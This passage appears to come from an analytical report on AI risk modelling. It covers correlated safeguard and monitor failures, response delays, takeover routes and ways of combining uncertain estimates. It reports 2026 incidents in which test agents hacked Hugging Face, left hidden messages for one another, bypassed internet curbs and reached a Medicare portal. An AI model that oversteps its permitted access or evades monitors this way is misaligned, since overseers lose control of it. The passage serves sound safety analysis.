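Time pressure affects human safeguards as well. A company in a hurry may shorten its tests, skip an audit and give reviewers too much to read in the same week. Suppose three safeguards each fail 2% of the time in calm periods and 18% in rushed ones, and half of all periods are rushed. Each fails 10% of the time on average. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, all three fail together 0.29% of the time, nearly three times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the averages. If an intelligence explosion makes every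 period rushed, this rate doubles to 0.58%.

The most worrying cause is safety research done by the systems it is supposed to check. If one AI system designs the monitor, writes the release tests and develops the fixes, a single misunderstanding can weaken all three. The human audit may not catch the misunderstanding either, because it could be one of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues argue human reviewers tend to miss. A deliberately uncooperative system would have reason to look for acts that get past every safeguard, so failure rates measured on accidental errors would be poor evidence about β.

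### How much diversity helps

Extra safeguards are still worth having. In the table, three safeguards with a correlation of 0.56 reduce the failure rate from 10% to 5.9%, and a β of 10% allows a ninefold reduction. Companies can also choose safeguards that differ from each other more than two AI monitors do, such as a monitor and limits on what a system can access.

Companies can also measure and lower the correlation between models' failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how different 38 models were by testing how well their answers to open-ended questions compressed together. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the most different pairs had 48% less correlated failure than the most similar pairs. This is an association, so choosing different models may not achieve the full reduction, but companies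 can use the method to look for better backups before a failure.

Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones can also help, but only if the added judges are good enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier judges, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On the same questions, however, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

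A low measured correlation can also be misleading. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on questions where a group of judges with a shared bias had favoured the other response. With a fifth of the answers reversed, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the panel's most confident verdicts were right only 79% of the time. All these measurements also need trusted answers, which people may not have when judging the work of AI systems far more capable than they are.

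### Reporting an unknown correlation

If a modeller knows only that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail together could be anything from zero to 10%. Zero would require them to fail on different occasions, and the evidence on AI errors gives little reason to expect that. The most favourable plausible assumption is that they fail independently, which gives 0.1%. Reporting that figure alone would present an assumption as a finding, so the modeller should at least also report the 10% result for fully dependent failures and a central estimate, along with the β used for that estimate and the shared causes considered.

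A correlation coefficient alone is also not enough. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that some common measures of correlation depend on how often each component fails, so they can rank two systems in the wrong order. It cites a system of three AI agents whose joint error rate was 3.53 times what it would have been if their errors were independent. That ratio, reported with the individual failure rates, is much easier to use in a risk model than a correlation coefficient.

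The best evidence comes from testing all the safeguards together on the same attempts, but this takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that three safeguards fail together no more than 0.1% of the time, a company would need about 3,000 independent trials without a joint failure. With 300, it could rule out only rates above about 1%.

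## Whether danger is seen and acted on in time

A safeguard that works may still come too late to prevent harm. Many arguments about an intelligence explosion assume that signs of danger appear early and that people respond to them. Forethought, for example, lists monitoring for early signs among its mitigations. In EleutherAI's model, by contrast, nobody changes policy because of what they observe. Assuming early signs and a response lowers the estimate of risk, while assuming no response raises it. The size of the error in either case depends on how long people take to respond.

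### Four steps and the doubling time

A response has four steps: a sign of danger appears, someone recognises what it means, someone with authority decides what to do, and the action takes effect. If these steps take L months in total and capability doubles every d months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the action takes effect.

Suppose a sign of danger takes two months to appear, recognizing it takes one month, deciding what to do takes two, and acting takes one. Over those six months, capability grows 2.3-fold if it doubles every five months and 64-fold if it doubles every month. Even if AI monitors cut recognition to a day, the other three steps still take five months, in which capability grows 32-fold at the faster rate.

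Each step can also fail outright. If each of the four steps has an independent 80% chance of success, all four succeed only 41% of the time. A modeller who considers only whether a warning sign will appear would put the chance of success at 80%.

### Observed misbehaviour as a warning

EleutherAI tested a simple warning rule on its simulated worlds. When AI labour equals human labour, an observer checks whether the observed rate of misbehaviour is above today's level. Overall, 35% of the worlds end well, meaning that the uncooperative share stays below the 10% threshold. That share is 60% among worlds where the observed rate is at or below today's level, and 29% among worlds where it is above. If the observer checks when AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79% and 22%.

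These percentages imply roughly how often each combination occurs in 100 worlds.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Low reading, ends well | Low reading, ends badly | High reading, ends well | High reading, ends badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12 | 8 | 23 | 57 |
| Five times | 18 | 5 | 17 | 60 |

The first test misses only 8 of the 65 bad worlds, but it gives a false alarm in 23 of the 35 good ones. A government that acted on every alarm would often act unnecessarily, and one that had seen several false alarms might stop responding to them.

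The table also shows that an estimate depends strongly on the assumed response. If nobody responds, 65 worlds end badly. If people respond to every high reading at the first test and the response always works, 8 do. If the same response works half the time, about 37 do. None of these figures is a forecast, partly because EleutherAI deliberately included very high leakage rates in the sample.

Waiting for the more reliable reading risks acting too late, because AI labour must first grow fivefold, which takes almost a year if it doubles every five months. Among the sampled worlds where the uncooperative share ends above 20%, a quarter pass 20% within five months of AI labour equalling human labour, and half have passed it by the time AI labour is ten times human labour. Between a quarter and a half of these worlds have therefore passed 20% before the more reliable reading is available.

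The observed rate of misbehaviour is an imperfect signal because it equals the true rate multiplied by observability, the share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers. If the true rate is 4% and monitoring covers 60% of misbehaviour, the observed rate is 2.4%. It is also 2.4% if the true rate is 12% and monitoring covers 20%. EleutherAI found that for every good path in its sample, there is a bad path whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's observed rate indefinitely.

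A margin of two percentage points is large when today's observed rate is about 2.5%, so this finding is less striking than it sounds. But real measurements are also imprecise. OpenAI's reported deception rates for o3 and GPT-5.2 Thinking differ by more than three points. Newer audits also tend to find more misbehaviour in the same model, as EleutherAI found in Anthropic's system cards, so a higher rate may partly reflect a better audit.

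The observed rate cannot exceed the true rate, so an observed rate of 20% proves that the true rate has passed the 10% threshold. No low reading can show with the same certainty that a path is safe. By the time AI labour equals human labour, a third of the sampled paths are already more than one point away from every good path.

In the model, misbehaviour remains partly visible because uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of evading monitors. If monitors detect only 10% of misbehaviour and the true rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the observed rate jumps from 0.5% to 5% before the new systems have had time to hide. A sudden failure like the one in *AI 2027* would therefore leave a visible hump in the data. A gradual failure with very poor monitoring might not, although EleutherAI considers the monitoring in its example of this implausibly poor.

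### How much data shows acceleration

Observers could also watch the pace of progress. Li and colleagues calculated how much data an observer would need to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. They used a version of the growth model in which improvements arrive one at a time, at random intervals, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Under steady exponential growth, the average rate of improvements stays constant, while in an explosion each improvement raises it. The observer records the first n waiting times and then decides once which process she is watching. Her error rate must be at most 5% in either case.

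Each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by an amount ℓ. In the example from Li and colleagues, the growth exponent p is 1.39, and ℓ is p − 1 times the logarithm of the factor by which one improvement multiplies capability. If each improvement doubles capability, ℓ is 0.27, and the average wait for each improvement is 24% shorter than for the one before.

The required number of improvements follows in three steps:

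- After k improvements, the two possible arrival rates differ by kℓ on the logarithmic scale. A single waiting time is very noisy, and adds about (kℓ)² to a measure S of how distinguishable the two processes are.
- Adding these contributions over n improvements gives S ≈ ℓ²n³/3.
- The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour one process over the other, is roughly normally distributed. Its mean is S/2 in the direction of the true process, and its variance is S. The observer is wrong 5% of the time when the mean is 1.645 standard deviations from zero, so √S/2 must equal 1.645.

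Solving for n gives n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3). The derivation is sound, but the formula is an approximation for small ℓ. For improvements of 1%, 10% and 100%, it gives 129, 29 and 7.6, while the exact numbers are 130, 30 and 9. The table uses the exact numbers and starts from growth equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The last column is the average time from the decision until capability becomes infinite.

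| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Expected time to the decision | Capability by then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 times | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17 times | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 512 times | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000 times | 0.3 months |

The observer can recognise an explosion with most of the time still ahead if progress consists of many small improvements, but only near the end if it comes in a few large jumps. Nobody knows which case is closest to real AI research, because the size of an "improvement" doesn't correspond directly to anything observable. Deployment delays rule out infinite growth, so the time left is not a literal deadline.

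The assumptions make the observer's task much easier. She knows the initial rate and exactly how fast progress would accelerate, and she sees every improvement when it happens. The acceleration begins at the start of her record. If she did not know the initial rate, Li and colleagues expect that she would need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no test with a fixed number of observations would reliably detect it. If she tested after every improvement instead of once, she would need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms.

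The result also depends on λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel and is 1.40 in this example. If λ is 0.3 and the returns to research are the same, the acceleration is gentler, which makes it harder to detect but leaves more time afterwards. The formula then gives about 21 doublings instead of nine. They would take nearly five years, and about two years would remain.

Real observers don't see a clean series of improvements. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, three of which it withdrew a day later because of a sign error. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and notes that nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues' first policy priority is better visibility,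 including through auditors based inside the companies. These auditors could see internal records that the mathematical observer doesn't have, so the limits in the table would not apply to them.

Capability tests can also reach a ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If a time horizon of 16 hours kept doubling every 89 days, it would reach about 275 hours in a year, but the test result might be "at least 16 hours" on both dates. A modeller who took the unchanged result as evidence of slower growth would understate the risk.

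### Starting early enough

Recognising an explosion completes only two of the four steps. If each improvement doubles capability, Li and colleagues find that the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times. This range does not narrow relative to the doubling time as the explosion approaches, because the same random process continues after each improvement, only faster.

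If a response takes twelve months, people would have to start it while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double to have a 95% chance of finishing before capability becomes infinite. In the example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months at the outset, so people who started on the first day would have an 86% chance of finishing in time. If they waited for nine doublings to confirm the acceleration, they would have almost no chance.

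One possible response is to put more AI labour into oversight. Li and colleagues model this as a race in which a fixed share of AI labour improves oversight and the rest improves capability. Oversight research has its own λ and β, written here as λ_S and β_S. Dividing the oversight equation by the capability equation removes time. If λ_S is above p − 1, oversight eventually grows in proportion to capability raised to this power:

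(λ_S − (p − 1)) / β_S

Oversight grows more slowly than capability if the power is below 1 and faster if it is above 1. If λ_S is below p − 1, oversight levels off while capability keeps growing. The algebra is correct, but nobody has measured λ_S or β_S, and treating the ratio of oversight to capability as a measure of safety is an assumption.

Suppose λ_S is 1.40, the same as for capability research, but oversight research gets harder faster, with a β_S of 1.5. The power is then 0.67, so ten doublings of capability raise it about a thousandfold and oversight only about a hundredfold. Doubling the share of labour devoted to oversight from 10% to 20% eventually makes oversight about 2.1 times as good at any given level of capability, but a little over three further doublings of capability use up that advantage. Those doublings would take more than a year if capability doubled every five months,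 and about three weeks if it doubled weekly. A larger share for oversight can therefore gain valuable time, but capability still eventually outpaces oversight.

### Delays in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, providing the clearest recent measurement of response delays. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the intrusion to 11 July and reports that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

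*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs OpenAI's side of the events from a talk the company gave at a security conference. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July and discovered its role the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion, and published its full account, a 37-page report, on 26 August. A separate 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another research group, appeared the same day but covered only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

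If AI labour doubles every five months, it grows by about 5% in ten days and by 23% in the 46 days before the full account. Delays of this length would hardly matter at today's pace. If capability doubled every ten days, it would increase 24-fold in the same 46 days.

Ten days also understates the delay, because it starts from the attack. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI's agents first misused an internal system on 8 May. Nearly two months later, on 4 July, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the immediate fault and deleted messages that the agents had left for one another, but this did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face a week later.

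The test that led to the attack ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in public products, because it was meant to measure the models' full cyber capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed better monitoring during internal testing. Estimates of observability based on public products may therefore be too high for the internal research where an intelligence explosion would begin.

A second incident took longer to come to light. An AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026. Its developer learned of this in August, at least a month later, and told the government in September. A regulator who relied on the developer's report would have been unaware of the incident for at least two months.

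Known incidents are also a biased sample, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still hidden. Suppose investigators find three incidents after 10, 30 and 60 days, while a fourth remains hidden after 200. The average delay for the known incidents is 33 days, but the average for all four is at least 75. Detection can also get much faster without organisations finding a larger share of problems themselves. EleutherAI cites cybersecurity data in which detection times fell from about 205 days to about 11 over a decade, while the share of intrusions that organisations detected themselves stayed near 43%.

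### Evidence that institutions respond

Companies did act once they recognised the danger. By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. It also imposed strict infrastructure controls that slowed its research. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

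OpenAI's next response was faster. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) traced the pause to an incident on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and, by 25 September, had announced a much broader pause in training its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. If that is correct, the response took much longer than five days.

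These pauses are strong evidence against the assumption in EleutherAI's model that developers will carry on regardless of what they see. They also show that the simple calculation of growth during a response can overstate that growth, because a pause can slow capability growth while people complete the remaining steps. In the earlier example with a five-month doubling time, a complete pause at the end of the third month would limit six-month growth to 1.5-fold instead of 2.3-fold.

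That benefit depends on someone recognising the sign, and it covers only the developers that pause. Both companies acted voluntarily, after incidents serious enough to attract attention. The September incident happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls in response to the first one. A realistic model would therefore include a response, but one that takes time, can fail and is less likely to start when the warning is ambiguous.

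## Combining uncertain inputs into one probability

Nobody knows the true values of a risk model's inputs, such as growth rates, leakage, the correlation between safeguards, how long a response to danger would take and how often it would fail. Running the model once with a best guess for every input is the easiest way to get one probability, but the result can be far from the expected risk. The expected risk is the average of the model's results over all the combinations of values the inputs might take, weighted by how likely each combination is.

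In the invented example with two growth rates, capability doubled either six times or twice in a year. Oversight doubled three times, and humans lost control if capability got three doublings ahead. The estimated risk was 50%. If the modeller had entered the average of four doublings instead, capability would have finished only one doubling ahead, and the estimate would have been zero.

### How a curve changes the average

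That example has a sharp threshold, but a smooth curve has a similar effect. The logistic curve, for instance, turns log-odds into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of −3 mean odds of about 1 to 20, or a probability of 4.7%. Suppose a modeller's best guess for x is −3, but she gives equal weight to −5.5, −3 and −0.5. The average of the three probabilities is 14.3%, about three times the 4.7% implied by her best guess, even though that guess is as likely to be too high as too low. The table repeats the calculation for higher starting points, again with values 2.5 below and above the best guess.

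| Best guess for x | Probability at the lower value | At the best guess | At the higher value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 37.8% | 14.3% |
| 0 | 7.6% | 50% | 92.4% | 50% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 85.7% |

At low probabilities, the curve gets steeper as x rises. Raising x from −3 by 2.5 adds 33 percentage points to the probability, while lowering it by the same amount removes only about four. At high probabilities, the curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so raising x adds less than lowering it by the same amount removes. Uncertainty about x therefore raises an estimate of 4.7% but lowers one of 95.3% to 85.7%.

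On this curve, a symmetric spread always moves the average towards 50%, and a wider spread moves it further. With values only 1 above and below −3, the average is 6.2%. A lopsided spread can have the opposite effect. If the modeller gives 60% weight to −5.5, 35% to −3 and 5% to −0.5, the average is 3.8%, below the best guess.

In EleutherAI's model, accounting for uncertainty lowers a high estimate of risk. With central values for every input, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% threshold. A modeller who ran only this case would conclude that a high-risk outcome was certain. When EleutherAI drew seven of the inputs at random, 65% of the worlds ended above the threshold. The comparison is rough because the ranges are not centred exactly on the best guesses. Self-propagation, for example, ranges from 0.85 to 1.35, but its central value is 1.

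### Carlsmith's six steps

Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of a series of events instead of simulating a race. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six steps to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe (an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. It covers AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy.

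| Step | Probability if all earlier steps happen | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
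| Power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the steps. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He is unsure how hard it will be to build safe systems, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. A system would deliberately hide its faults only if it had a particular combination of incentives, and developers will probably be looking for this. He also thinks humanity might recover even after a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and very far from disempowering everyone.

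Multiplying the steps is correct only if each probability takes full account of the earlier ones, and Carlsmith warns that people find this hard. As an invented example, suppose that the first three steps have happened and an intelligence explosion is as likely as not. In an explosion, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 90%, and the chance of disempowerment is 65%. Without one, the chances are 40% and 15%. The averages are 65% and 40%, as in the table, and their product is 26%. But the chance of both events is 32%, because heavy damage is a sign of an explosion, which makes disempowerment more likely. Using 32% raises the six-step total from 5.1% to 6.4%. Carlsmith's argument does not require an explosion, but he does say that automated AI development could leave people less time to learn from failures and correct them.

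The total is also very sensitive to the inputs. Carlsmith got about 1% with low estimates for the steps and about 40% with high ones. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. As on the logistic curve, the probability can rise much further above 5% than it can fall below it. Weighting 1%, 5% and 40% equally gives an average of about 15%, although Carlsmith gives no reason to think they are equally likely.

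### Too many steps or too few

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. A forecaster who dislikes giving any step a very high probability might put each of six steps at 80%, which gives a total of 26%. At 70% each, the total is 12%. Carlsmith cites the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Splitting one step into two can also lower the total, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new. If the original step has a probability of 80%, each half needs about 89% to give the same result. If she gives each half 80%, the total falls to 64%.

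The chain can also leave out routes to the same outcome. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without having all the abilities on Carlsmith's list. Carlsmith therefore describes estimates based on his premises as lower bounds.

But shortening the chain can make the estimate too high. Leaving out a necessary step has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. Without the step about the difficulty of building safe systems, Carlsmith's total would be 12.8% instead of 5.1%. He replies to the critics that some events really do require many conditions, and that an argument with few steps can hide several conditions inside one step. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he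 was trying to be consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

A modeller can also put survival at the end of the chain instead of catastrophe. If humans must solve six problems to survive, and each has an 80% chance of being solved, the chance of survival is 26% and the risk is 74%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, links this framing to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who expects many developers to be capable of causing a catastrophe and thinks that several things must go right to prevent one. The opposing view is that a fixed list of conditions for survival is too demanding, because humanity has never needed a complete plan to get through earlier dangers.

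The MTAIR project aims to handle such disagreements by treating several detailed models as competing experts and weighting each one. So far, the article's working version contains only one detailed model, based on Carlsmith's steps. The version combines this model with five broader arguments, including the analogy with humans displacing other species and the mixed record of past predictions of catastrophe. Users choose how much weight to give each part.

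Participants in a workshop on the model discussed several routes to an AI takeover. In one, people hand more and more power to a system that seems well behaved and gains its resources legally. In another, AI systems carry out a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. In a third, AI takes over suddenly after a very rapid rise in capability. Carlsmith's requirement of a trillion dollars of damage along the way fits some of these routes poorly, so a single chain cannot easily represent them all.

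Giving even a small weight to a second model can change the estimate considerably. If a modeller gives 90% weight to a chain that puts the risk at 5%, and 10% weight to the survival chain that puts it at 74%, the combined estimate is 11.9%. Other additions would lower the estimate, such as a correction for "sleepwalk bias". The MTAIR article describes this as forecasters' tendency to underestimate how strongly people will act to prevent a disaster once they are warned.

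### The typical world and the average world

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, also posted under the pseudonym Froolow, Bates argues that people overestimate AI risk because they misjudge the result of multiplying uncertain probabilities. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject about a version of Carlsmith's chain, then combined their answers into many artificial forecasts. More than half of these forecasts put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI below 3%. A third put it below 1%, and about 8% put it above 35%.

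Low forecasts are common because a single unlikely step is enough to make the whole product small. For example, if a chain has two steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and all four combinations are equally likely, the risk is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average is 25%, the same as if both steps had a probability of 50%, even though the risk is below 10% in three of the four cases.

The MTAIR article shows the same effect with Carlsmith's numbers. As the uncertainty about each step grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean falls only slightly. The mean falls because the model widens the spread of each step's probability while keeping its median fixed. As on the logistic curve, this lowers the mean of any step whose median is above 50%, which is true of four of Carlsmith's six.

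The mean stays constant only if the uncertainties about the steps are independent. For two uncertain probabilities x and y:

average of (x × y) = average of x × average of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive if x tends to be high when y is high. In the two-step example, if the steps are either both 10% or both 90%, the risk is either 1% or 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. The MTAIR model treats the steps as independent, although the article says they probably are not.

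Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives low forecasts much more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same forecasts is about 9.7%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for pooling the opinions of equally informed people, so 1.6% may be a reasonable summary of what a group thinks, but it is a poor estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. If nine worlds in ten have a 1% risk and the tenth has a 60% risk, the typical risk is 1%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 6.9%.

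Bates borrowed the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper in which Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimated how many civilisations exist in our galaxy and how likely it is that there are no others. That probability depends on how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation, and greater uncertainty increases that share even if the average number stays high. The MTAIR article correctly argues that the reassuring result does not carry over to AI, because the probability of catastrophe depends on the average.

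The typical risk also depends on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities. An average risk of 10% could mean that half of all worlds have a risk of 19% and half have 1%, or that a tenth have 91% and the rest have 1%. If she keeps dividing until each world either has a catastrophe or does not, the typical risk is zero for any average below 50%. Depending on the framing, the typical risk can also be higher than the average. If humans need to solve two problems to survive, and the chance of solving each is either 10% or 90%, the median risk is 91% and the average is 75%.

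Bates's strongest point is that if the risk is very high in a few worlds and low in most, finding out which kind of world this is could be worth a great deal. A single figure, such as the 6.9% in the example with nine low-risk worlds and one high-risk world, doesn't show this. Suppose that in that example a catastrophe costs 100 units and a perfect safeguard costs 2. Buying the safeguard in every case costs 2. If research costing 0.5 could identify the high-risk world first, people would buy the safeguard only there, and the total expected cost would be 1.6, including the losses they would accept in the low-risk worlds.

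Bates suggests starting with whether humanity could stop a misbehaving AI that already had substantial resources, because the answer best distinguishes low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. Bates does not call the risk negligible, and says the results hold only under quite specific assumptions about the model's structure.

### Inputs that change over time

All these calculations treat each input as fixed but unknown, though real conditions may also change over time. EleutherAI gives the example of a new way for uncooperative behaviour to spread, which works until developers block it. To explore the effect of such changes, EleutherAI let self-propagation and leakage vary during each run.

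| Variation over time | Share of worlds that stay below 10%, extreme swings rare | Extreme swings more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Moderate (20%) | 29% | 25% |
| High (40%) | 27% | 20% |

Variation made the outcome worse in every test. According to EleutherAI, a period that favours cooperative AI adds little lasting safety, while one that favours uncooperative AI raises the chance of permanently losing control. In the model, a larger pool of uncooperative AI also does more to evade monitoring, so some of the damage may outlast the conditions that caused it.

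On the logistic curve, by contrast, uncertainty lowered any estimate above 50%. Conditions that change from year to year can have the opposite effect. Suppose the yearly chance of permanently losing control is either 1% or 19%, and both are equally likely. If the same value applies for ten years, the total risk is about 49%, because half of the possible worlds face only a 1% risk every year. If the value is drawn independently each year, the total risk is about 65%, because almost every world has several dangerous years and losing control in any one of them is permanent. A modeller who draws each input once and keeps it constant leaves out this added risk.

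EleutherAI calls the test exploratory and says its model is not especially good at representing the loss of control itself. Volatility matters mainly because it could trigger a loss of control, so the direction of the effect deserves more confidence than the percentages.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Varying the inputs, even over time, still assumes that the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument is correct. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

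P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own argument. Even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimated risk would still be about one in ten million.

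Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, but they also examine an earlier safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The Brookhaven analysis used about 30 steps to show that the yearly chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the reported risk. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it relied on the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, when observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion a year, so the error turned out not to matter, but nobody knew that when the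 collider started.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations. In an AI risk model, Jones's equation might not describe automated research, the modeller might leave out an important feedback loop, or the code might contain a mistake. If the modeller is 95% confident in the theory, 80% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the calculations, the chance that all three are sound is about 75%.

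For the three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, a company that assumes independence would report a 0.1% chance that all three fail. If there is a 25% chance that its analysis is flawed, and the true figure would then be 5%, the overall probability is about 1.3%, or 13 times what the company reported. Adding decimal places to the original calculation would not help, but a separate argument for the same conclusion would, provided that the two do not share weak points. Two growth models that both start from Jones's equation share that equation as a weak point.

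Allowing for the chance that a model is flawed can raise or lower its risk estimate. If a model puts the risk at 95%, and there is a 25% chance that it is flawed and the true risk is 50%, the estimate falls to about 84%. An estimate like Carlsmith's 5% could move either way. With the same chance of a flaw, it falls to 4% if the risk given a flawed model is 1%, but rises to 8.75% if that risk is 20%. Choosing the risk to assume if the model is flawed is the hardest part, because the model cannot supply it. Two people who agree on every equation and input can therefore still reach estimates that differ by a factor of two. Their disagreement becomes visible if both have to report the risk they would expect if the model were wrong.

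## What sensitivity analysis finds and what it misses

A single probability does not show which assumptions produced it. A risk estimate of 5% may come from a model in which every plausible set of inputs gives about 5%, or from one in which a rare combination of inputs gives 40%. Sensitivity analysis can distinguish these cases by varying a model's inputs or structure and recording how much the output changes, but its simplest form can miss the rare combination.

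### Changing one input at a time

The modeller first runs the model with every input at its central value. She then runs it with one input at the bottom of its range and again with that input at the top, keeping the others at their central values. She repeats this for each input, so ten inputs take 21 runs. Finally, she ranks the inputs by how much each one changed the output.

Suppose the risk of losing control is 40% if growth is fast and oversight is slow, and 2% otherwise. Fast growth and slow oversight each have a 30% chance, so the central case has neither. A modeller who changes one input at a time from the central case would find that the risk stays at 2%, and would report that neither input matters, although changing both raises it to 40%.

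The result depends on the central case. If the central case already assumes fast growth, making oversight slow raises the risk from 2% to 40%, while changing the growth rate still has no effect, so oversight appears to be the only assumption that matters.

Changing one input at a time takes few runs and works well when inputs act separately. It can also reveal where the result changes sharply near the central case, such as when returns to research are close to 1. But ten inputs with three possible values each have 59,049 combinations, and this method tests only 21 of them, none of which changes two or more inputs together.

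### Inputs that occur together

The expected risk in the example depends on how often fast growth and slow oversight coincide. If they are independent, they coincide 9% of the time, and the risk is 5.4%. With a correlation of 0.5, the risk is 9.4%. If they always occur together, they coincide 30% of the time, and the risk is 13.4%. Each condition has a 30% chance in all three cases, so we can't tell which case is right from the separate ranges.

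There are good reasons to expect fast growth and slow oversight to occur together. A company in a close race has an incentive both to push research as fast as possible and to rush its safety checks. However, AI labour that speeds up research can also speed up monitoring, which would make this dangerous combination less likely. The case for expecting it is strongest where oversight still depends on people.

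As with nested oversight, ignoring a link can also overstate the risk. If either condition were enough to cause failure, the chance of failure would be 51% if the conditions were independent, but only 30% if they always occurred together.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs at once and works out how much each contributes to the spread of the results. It usually reports two numbers for each input, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input X and an output Y:

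first-order index = variance of (average Y for each value of X) / variance of Y

total index = average of (variance of Y when only X is unknown) / variance of Y

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of X. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the value of every other input. A total index well above the first-order index means that X matters mainly in combination with other inputs.

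The modeller can estimate both indices from pairs of runs:

- To get the first-order index of growth, she draws a full set of inputs, then keeps the growth value and redraws everything else. Over many such pairs, the correlation between the two outputs is the index.
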